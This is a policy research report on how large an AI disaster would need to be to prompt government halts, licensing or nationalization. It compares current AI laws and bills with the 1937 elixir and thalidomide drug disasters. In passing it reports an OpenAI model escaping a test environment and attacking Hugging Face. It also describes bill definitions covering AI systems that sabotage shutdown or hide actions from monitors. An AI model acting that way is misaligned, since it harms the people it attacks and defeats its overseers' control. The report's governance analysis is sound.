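# How Large an AI Incident Would Have to Be to Bring a Halt, Licensing or Nationalization: Evidence from 2024–2026 and Earlier Disasters

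## The question and its terms

Many people who want governments to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) expect that to happen only after a disaster, but they disagree about how bad the disaster would have to be. Some give a death toll, others name a past accident of roughly the size they have in mind, and a few doubt that even a very large disaster would be enough.

Death tolls alone do not explain which past disasters led to restrictions. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023), a catalogue of events that activists have used to argue for controls on a technology, lists the harm as "too small to measure". Yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades afterwards. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a virus laboratory in Wuhan. By December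 2023, when AI Impacts compiled its catalogue, that suspicion had led to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research but no significant change in policy. School shootings regularly dominate American politics for a while, but *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) observes that they do not often change the law.

Utilities had cancelled many planned nuclear plants before the accident, and safety rules were already getting stricter, so the accident may only have sped up a decline that had already begun. Any estimate for AI has to account for two problems. The number of deaths predicts the response poorly, and it is often hard to tell how much of the response the disaster caused.

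### What would count as a response

How large an incident would have to be depends on the government response in question. A new reporting form and a ban are both government actions, but they surely have different thresholds. This report considers halts, licensing and nationalization.

A halt is a binding government order that stops the development, release or use of a class of AI systems, or of one named model, temporarily or permanently. Germany's decision to close all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 is an example from another industry. A halt can also be narrow and brief. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), three days after its release. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, attributes the order to the model's alarming skill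 at cyberattacks in testing, and adds that the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The narrowest and shortest kind of halt can therefore happen without any deaths, but it is not known how many deaths it would take to bring a halt that covers many models or lasts for years.

Licensing forbids anyone to train, release or export an AI system without prior government permission. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the examples of aeroplanes and medicines in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. Manufacturers cannot sell either until it has met the safety requirements. Licensing differs from a halt in that it changes the default, so that a release waits until an official agrees instead of going ahead unless an official steps in.

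Nationalization means government ownership or operational control of AI developers or their models. Britain's takeover of its coal mines in 1947 is a clear example of ownership. A government can also take control without ownership, as the United States did when it ran the railways during the First World War while shareholders kept their shares.

Several weaker steps often appear in the same news stories as a halt, licensing or nationalization. A disclosure duty makes a company tell the government or the public something, an audit lets outsiders check its work, and liability makes it pay for harm afterwards. Voluntary pledges, such as the safety rules that the Biden administration brokered with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (Fortune, 2023), are not binding. A company pause is a developer's own decision to stop work, which the developer can reverse. A measure is one of these weaker steps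 if a company that has fully complied with it can still release its model against the government's wishes.

Some published writing uses "licensing" more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, lists "compute-threshold-based licensing" among instruments now in force or under development and cites the European Union's AI law. (Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model.) But developers of the largest models do not need a European permit before they train. Their duties are closer to disclosure and audit. The EU's code of practice for such models has signatories identify, assess and mitigate serious risks and report incidents, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Counting these duties as licensing would imply that licensing can be introduced without a disaster.

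### How events change policy

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published what became the most widely used account of how policy changes, based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three mostly independent streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the party balance, interest groups and the national mood. Policy can change when all three favour it at once, but that window usually closes soon. A disaster acts mainly on the first stream. It can make a problem impossible to ignore, but officials still need a bill to pass and a president who does not oppose it.

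Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea of a "focusing event", which pushes a problem onto the agenda, so that it could be measured. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or suggestive of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that different kinds of disaster produce different politics. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and public anger ended what Birkland counts as a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, in his view,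 because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarized.

Birkland later came to think his early theory was too mechanical. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference draft, he argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but does not guarantee policy change. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, add that policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates rather than after a single event. If that holds for AI, a later incident may need fewer deaths than the first to bring about policy change.

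This work is hard to apply to AI. Birkland's definition fits a tanker on a reef very well but, as DeLeo and colleagues show, fits COVID-19 badly. The pandemic was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and although it took over the agenda of Congress and the press, they found little sign by 2021 of robust lessons for similar hazards. Some AI harms would resemble the tanker accident, but others, such as injuries scattered among millions of users or a break-in that investigators trace to an AI system weeks later, would be more like the pandemic. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) takes up an older complaint about Kingdon's theory, that policy often stays the same for years while all the supposed influences on it change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this by "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who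 gets a say in it. On their account, an event has to break such a monopoly before it can have much other effect.

### Terms for the event and for what it meets

A triggering event is one after which a government takes a restrictive step that it probably would not have taken at that time without the event. The Exxon Valdez spill counts even if Congress would eventually have passed an oil-spill law anyway, because the spill brought the law forward. Three Mile Island is a doubtful case for American nuclear power as a whole, because utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before the accident.

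The AI debate has its own term, "warning shot", which people use inconsistently. AI Impacts quotes one definition under which a warning shot must be a global catastrophe, and notes that other writers use the term for any event that raises concern, harmful or not. Here it means a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests candidates including a small-scale disaster, an AI system that slowly gathers resources on its own, and one that attempts some harmful action and fails. A warning shot can occur without triggering anything. If a government acts simply because of the number of victims, the triggering event can also fall short of being a warning shot, because it may not reveal much about larger dangers.

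Visibility is how widely, vividly and for how long the public and officials see an event. Birkland credits television with part of the Exxon Valdez spill's influence, because it could show the rest of the country oil on a pristine coast as the spill unfolded. He wonders whether the same spill would have mattered as much twenty years earlier. Attribution is the finding that a particular AI system caused a harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes alleged harms, and researchers have since proposed labels for how certain the cause is. Attribution is clear when informed opponents accept it. This standard is deliberately demanding, because a company accused of causing deaths will contest anything less, and officials who would rather not act can point to the dispute. Such doubt can last even after millions of deaths, as it has over the origin of COVID-19.

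Much also depends on which powers and bills already exist when the event happens. An existing power is legal authority that an official already holds to stop or restrict an activity. No new law passed in the three days between the release of Fable 5 and its suspension, so the Commerce Department must have relied on authority that it had, or claimed to have. A pending bill is a draft law, already before a legislature, that an event can help to pass. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examined how a crisis might lead to global coordination on AI, and found that crises seldom create new mechanisms of governance and more often activate existing ones. Their institute, Chatham House, therefore advises governments to draft agreements beforehand.

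Finally, a blocking actor is a person or body, such as a president or a legislative chamber, whose refusal is enough to stop a measure. Russell complained to NDTV that President Donald Trump "believes the entire story about the risks of AI is a hoax". A president who believes that could veto a licensing bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Yet a department of his own administration suspended Fable 5. The same person can block one of the outcomes and order another, so "the government" has no single threshold.

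### The guesses so far

The best-known guess is second-hand. Russell says the head of a leading AI company, whom he does not name, told him that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor explosion of 1986. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that the executive considered this the best case because governments might otherwise stay out until something much bigger and perhaps irreversible happened. Russell told NDTV much the same story, explaining that such a disaster "would get governments to regulate". His account is evidence of what one well-placed person believes, but it gives little indication of which kind of regulation the executive had in mind, since even a disclosure law would fit the wording.

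"Chernobyl-scale" is also imprecise, because figures for Chernobyl's deaths vary by a factor of 300. According to Gilman, who interviewed him, Russell put the toll at around 4,000 lives and the cost at roughly a trillion dollars in today's money. AI Impacts gives about 30 deaths in the first three months and a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 excess cancer deaths later, which others dispute. Governments agreed two new nuclear treaties within months of the explosion, when they had seen only the early deaths but feared many more. The AI disasters that Russell sketched would not resemble a burning reactor. One was a cyberattack that disables a national power grid or freezes a financial system for weeks, killing people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. Many of those deaths would be hard to film, and some would be hard to attribute.

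People in informal online discussions have for some time cited 100,000 deaths as the number needed "to shut it all down", which is 25 times Russell's toll for Chernobyl. The figure seems to be a hunch. Others in the same discussions have said a million, or tens or hundreds of millions, and one expected the threshold to rise as more money went into AI. The most useful objection was to the idea of a fixed number. One commenter supposed that three thousand Americans killed on camera by humanoid robots would cause more outrage than a million killed by a virus that investigators traced to an AI system six months later.

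A 2024 proposal called a warning shot convincing if more than half of policymakers wanted to stop AI development after it, whatever the death toll. This is a fairly good measure because a survey could track it, but it doesn't help with forecasting because it defines the event by the reaction one wants to predict. It also matches only loosely how governments decide, because a blocking actor can defeat a majority in favour of a halt, and an official with existing powers can order one without a majority.

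Other estimates lie far outside this range in both directions. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that credible near misses, in which perhaps nobody dies, could make further large steps in AI politically or legally infeasible. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, fears that even a disaster comparable to the atomic bombing would not unite humanity enough to deal with the danger, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) doubts that a warning shot alone would slow the race at all. These sources disagree partly because they address different questions. Garton Ash is writing about cooperation among rival powers, which is much harder to get than an order from one government to one company. Some real disagreement remains, and none of these guesses comes with a checkable derivation.

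A better estimate has to start with definitions of the outcomes, the powers officials already hold, and any casualty thresholds already written into law, which nobody needs to guess. The historical cases come next and have to include disasters that changed nothing, because a list of only triggering events would make almost any disaster look sufficient. They should be compared with the AI harms of 2024 to 2026 and any policy that followed each. It makes sense to estimate the death toll a future AI event would need to bring about each outcome, probably as a range, only after weighing visibility and attribution across those cases. Each range then needs to be checked for ways it could mislead, including the possibility that a disaster makes governments race harder to build AI.

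## Powers to stop or license AI, and the casualty figures written into law

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export control powers were used to suspend Fable 5. Lawmakers wrote those powers mainly to govern what leaves the country, but the Commerce Department could use them without waiting for Congress.

A new law has to pass both chambers and get past the president, so an event has to be bad enough to persuade the most reluctant person whose agreement is necessary. An existing power can be used once the most willing official who holds it is persuaded, provided that no superior steps in, and that may take a far less severe event. Existing powers can also be used faster. In mid-September 2026 the House had one working week left before it recessed until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios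 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* If a disaster had struck in October, the Commerce Department could have acted the same day, while Congress would first have had to return to Washington.

Who may act under each law or bill therefore matters, as does whether they can act on a risk of harm or only after harm has happened.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the lowest casualty figure of the laws compared here, a single death. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. The definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The main consequence of a serious incident is a duty to report it.

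The power to restrict a general-purpose model comes from Article 93, which contains no casualty figure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the provider refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a limited halt in the sense used here, because it applies only to the EU market and the company can go on training the model and selling it elsewhere.

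European lawmakers created the power in Article 93 without a mass-casualty AI event, so a legislature can provide for halts before one happens. It is much harder to judge how readily the Commission would use the power against a large American company, and the article's wording gives little help.

### California, New York and Illinois

Most later American texts repeat the figures in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human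 oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The figures in SB 53 determine what companies must plan for and disclose. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers of frontier models have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model.

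The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought most of the text, including the definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

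The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a guide from Trahan's office to a federal bill discussed below, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes. It lists the subjects they share as disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In this report's terms, these are disclosure or audit laws, and none of them lets an official block a release.

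None of the three followed a mass-casualty AI event. In November 2026 the law firm Baker Botts wrote in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* that the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies had by then involved neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. But the strongest provisions did not survive. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. New York then dropped its own prohibition. These are only two cases, but they suggest that without a disaster, American states can pass disclosure rules much more easily than bans on release.

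### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adopts California's figures. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

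The Secretary can act before anyone dies, because a catastrophic risk is only a risk of harm. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so a Secretary might call a risk foreseeable and material at one chance in ten or at one in a thousand. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time, and so could keep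 a model out of use for years. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

Some large harms would still fall outside the definition. All the deaths have to arise from a single incident, so a hundred deaths among a chatbot's users over a year would probably not qualify. (States have passed separate chatbot laws.) The bill also doesn't count lost equity value as property damage, so an AI-driven stock-market crash could wipe out a trillion dollars without qualifying. And the model must have "materially" contributed, which makes attribution a legal question as well as a political one.

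*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, objects that the government would learn about many events but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control even if no harm followed, whereas an emergency order would require a risk on the 50-person scale. The objection is partly right, but a Secretary could treat a harmless escape as evidence that a worse one was likely, and a preliminary determination would be enough to support an order for the first 45 days.

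The FRONTIER Act would have the government license the independent organizations that assess the largest developers. Although the Act often uses the word "licensed," it would not require a license for AI itself, so a model would need no permit.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed much lower figures in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after an AI system's unintended conduct had killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, presented the bill as Congress's response to the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, and described the power as covering any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm". The introduced text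 is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, not just that a system is capable of such harm.

However, an incident is also covered, even if nobody is hurt, when a system sabotages an instruction to shut it down, conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or enters a "loss-of-control scenario". The definition of that last term is very broad and includes a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without authorization. Read literally, this would include many minor malfunctions, and the figure of 10 deaths would rarely determine whether an incident was covered. The main limit on the Secretary's power would be that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

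The bill also excludes anything that happens within structured testing. OpenAI's model broke out of a test environment before it attacked Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue over whether that attack, the year's best-known AI incident, would have counted.

The Secretary could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The text sets no expiry date for the order, and an appeal would not suspend it. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

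### Anthropic's draft, and the routes that a new law can close

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

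Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but would make a halt considerably harder. It leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons and adds a judge who can block the order. The word "imminent" may also raise the bar, because a judge might want evidence that the harm itself was close. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk could arguably be "present" today even if the harm might be a year away.

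Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. The company has an interest in the outcome because the law would regulate it and the government had suspended its models four months earlier.

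Stanciuc reports that the critics' main complaint was that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. It could, because it bars every department except Commerce from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act could have the same effect, since it would make its own emergency orders the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still cite another ground, such as espionage, but a court could ask whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason. At present, several officials may have some usable power to halt a model, and only one of them has to be willing to use it. If a new law leaves only one official with that power, it may take a more serious event to bring about a halt.

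### A ban without a casualty figure

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence" based on what a system can do. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

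This would be a broad halt, and the reviews could amount to licensing if a developer needed the agency's approval to proceed. People would probably dispute which systems count. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, lists other criteria from the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. The firm reports that the two sponsors introduced the bill in both houses in September.

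None of these bills provides for nationalization. An official could use them to stop a model but not to take it over and run it.

### China and international escalation

China already has something close to licensing for public chatbots. Under interim rules issued in 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm, and in practice it needs the regulator's approval before launch. The rules are largely meant to control content and did not follow an AI disaster.

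China's national emergency plan, which the Communist Party and the State Council revised in early 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that officials should prepare for. Chinese emergency law has up to four grades of severity but leaves the criteria to more specific rules. For workplace accidents, the top grade starts at 30 deaths. That figure governs how officials handle and investigate an accident and is not a threshold for halting AI, but it gives some idea of what Chinese administrators call an exceptionally serious event.

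Researchers have begun to propose severity scales for AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, grades losses of control by severity and persistence. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* addresses when an incident should involve other governments. Public health has had such criteria for years. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of an event that meets any two of four tests: serious impact, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. None of the tests sets a fixed death toll. Under similar tests, an AI system that was copying itself across borders could rank above a deadlier accident that was already over. Notification alone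 would not bring a halt, which would still require a government with the power to order one.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Harm threshold | Who may act | What they may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | One death for a serious incident; no figure for restricting a model | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
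| California SB 53 | In force | Risk of more than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | State attorney general | Can seek penalties; no halt |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law; takes effect January 2027 | Close to California's | State attorney general | Can seek penalties; no halt |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Catastrophic risk | State authorities | Disclosure and audit; no halt |
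| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Same figures as California, as a present or impending risk | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension for 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or a loss of control without casualties | Secretary of Homeland Security | Restriction or shutdown |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Bill in both houses | None; defined by capability | New federal agency | Permanent ban; pause until rules exist |
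| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Block on release or use |
| China's emergency plan | In force | No AI-specific figure | Party and state authorities | Emergency response |

### Permission to act and willingness to act

The figure of 50 deaths appears in California's law, the main federal bill and Anthropic's draft. These are not three independent judgements, because the figure in the later two comes from California's law. It sets how serious a risk must be before certain rules apply, and was not meant to predict when a government would act.

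The power to halt is also discretionary in every text that grants it. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary "may" issue an order, so the Secretary could lawfully do nothing after 60 deaths. The firmest duty is on the independent assessors, who would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary also works for a president who dismisses the danger, although that did not prevent the June suspension.

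The casualty figures in the bills have little to do with how hard each bill would be to pass. The Sanders–Casar ban requires no deaths to take effect, but getting it through Congress would probably take a far worse event than passing a disclosure law would. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

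All the bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act under which stronger state laws would survive. If a serious incident happens in 2027, Congress could still start from a worked-out text with sponsors in both parties.

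## How drug deaths led to licensing in 1938 and 1962

Of the AI bills before Congress in 2026, only the Sanders–Casar ban might require developers to get permission before releasing a model. American drug companies once needed no permission to sell a new medicine, but two disasters changed that. The first killed about a hundred Americans in 1937. The second, thalidomide, injured thousands of children abroad and very few in the United States, yet it led to the stricter law.

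### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had prescribed safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Diethylene glycol causes kidney failure. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September.

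Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11. The association's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard of the deaths on October 14. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* reports that it put more than 300 people in hospital. This toll is well above the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53, although lawyers could dispute whether poisonings spread over 15 states and two months were a single incident.

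The company's owner did not accept the laboratory's finding. Time magazine reported that he was telling customers the sulfanilamide might be to blame, even after pathologists working for the FDA had attributed all 73 deaths traced by then to the solvent. But his product had killed people whichever ingredient was responsible, so the dispute was of little use to opponents of regulation.

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not forbid the sale of a lethal medicine, but inspectors could seize this one as misbranded because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and it contained no alcohol. Ballentine notes that if the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field staff joined the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, so less than six gallons caused all the deaths. Some deaths were discovered only because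 inspectors kept asking. A South Carolina doctor said that none of the five patients he had given the elixir to had died, but an inspector who asked around town found that four had.

### The clause that the deaths added

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, recounts its progress in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He thought licensing would protect consumers much better, if it was feasible, but that Congress would not have accepted it.

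Even the milder bill had opponents in almost every district. Makers of proprietary medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a product in many places at once. Apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule the FDA's limits on insecticide residue, and publishers feared losing advertising revenue. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of drug advertising, and in June 1936 the House rejected a compromise on that point by 190 votes to 70. The press hardly covered any of this. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

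Drugs had been killing Americans throughout those years, as Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, pointed out after the elixir deaths. Dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness, cinchophen had fatally damaged patients' livers, and radium preparations had poisoned people. The FDA had even exhibited dangerous and fraudulent products in a display that a reporter named the "Chamber of Horrors". None of this was enough to pass the bill. The elixir deaths differed in that a single product caused them all within about two months, and a third of the dead were children. The comparison is imperfect because the two sides had settled more of their differences by 1937, but the agency and many of the opponents were the same.

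Within six weeks of the first reports, both houses of Congress had requested the official account that became *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938). Senator Royal Copeland, the main bill's sponsor, introduced a short separate bill covering drugs that experts did not yet generally recognize as safe. It barred their sale across state lines until the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, had found them "not unsafe". The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. A fuller version by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, about eight months after the first reports.

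FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, says that public outcry over the deaths reshaped the drug provisions and propelled the whole bill through Congress. Cavers's account supports the first claim much better than the second. He saw little reason at any stage to doubt that some law would pass, and the earlier disputes over the bill continued after the deaths much as before. In March 1938 Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. In June the House passed a court-review clause for the apple growers that the Secretary of Agriculture thought would practically nullify the law, and negotiators from the two chambers then softened it. Cavers admits to being a biased judge, but these votes support his account.

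The new-drug clause is much better evidence of how a disaster can change legislation. No earlier version of the bill had contained it, and Cavers held the deaths "directly responsible" for it. He thought the disaster could have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap because it does not license AI models. In 1938 legislators filled the gap within months by adding a limited form of advance permission to a bill already before Congress.

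The clause still did not require a license. A company had to send the Secretary its safety tests, the drug's composition and the proposed label. It could start selling if the Secretary did nothing for 60 days, or for up to 180 if he wanted more time. No one had to approve the drug, although the FDA's history calls this "pre-market approval". The law also let the Secretary exempt new drugs that qualified experts were using in experiments, an exemption that became important in the thalidomide case.

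### Thalidomide and the five years it took to find the cause

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors were soon prescribing it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies distributed it in 46 countries and that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. John Swann, the FDA's historian, gives a lower figure of 8,000 to 10,000 in the FDA interview *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* counts only the 3,000 cases that doctors reported over five years. Nobody will ever know the true number, because many affected pregnancies probably ended in miscarriage or stillbirth, and Vargesson puts infant mortality among severely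 affected babies as high as 40%.

The first known case of thalidomide injury dates from 1956, but the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz did not identify the drug as the cause until November 1961. William McBride, a doctor in Australia, reached the same conclusion independently. The connection was hard to see because thalidomide does its damage between about the 20th and the 36th day after fertilization, roughly eight months before birth. The drug also had different names in different countries, and similar malformations sometimes occur without it. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, an article about an American cardiologist who investigated the disaster, lists heredity, pollution and nuclear tests among the other suspected causes.

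Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide from the German market almost as soon as Lenz's finding became public. Nobody had tested the drug on pregnant animals before giving it to people, according to *The History of Thalidomide*, and researchers first showed similar harm in rats and rabbits five months after the withdrawal. In 2015, scientists still could not fully explain how the drug harmed embryos. People could therefore agree that thalidomide caused the harm without agreeing on how, which is encouraging for attribution in AI, where even developers often cannot explain why a model did something.

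### Kelsey's refusal and Kefauver's bill

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined about a month earlier. Swann says she thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research. She sent the application back within the 60-day limit, and did not give in when the company complained to her superiors. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962. The law passed after the elixir deaths had allowed Kelsey to refuse the application before anyone at the FDA knew about the birth defects.

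Her refusal stopped the sale of thalidomide but not its distribution for testing. Merrell sent doctors a total of millions of pills in "so-called clinical trials", according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. Swann says more than 1,000 doctors gave the drug to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, over 600 of whom were pregnant. He counts about 17 American babies with the characteristic limb defects. In about seven of these cases, the parents had brought the drug from abroad.

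Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, had meanwhile been trying to change drug law. His hearings began in 1959 with a focus on high prices, then widened after a former drug company executive said that some products did not work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of his own party opposed it, and the Kennedy White House did not support it at first.

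Lenz's warning did not change this. The cardiologist Helen Taussig saw the injured children in Europe and told Congress about them in the spring of 1962, but Swann recalls only a couple of press reports. Kefauver and his staff then leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that they might still have the pills at home. Congress passed Kefauver's bill unanimously, according to another history by the FDA, and Kennedy signed it in October, eleven months after Lenz's warning but only three after the newspaper story.

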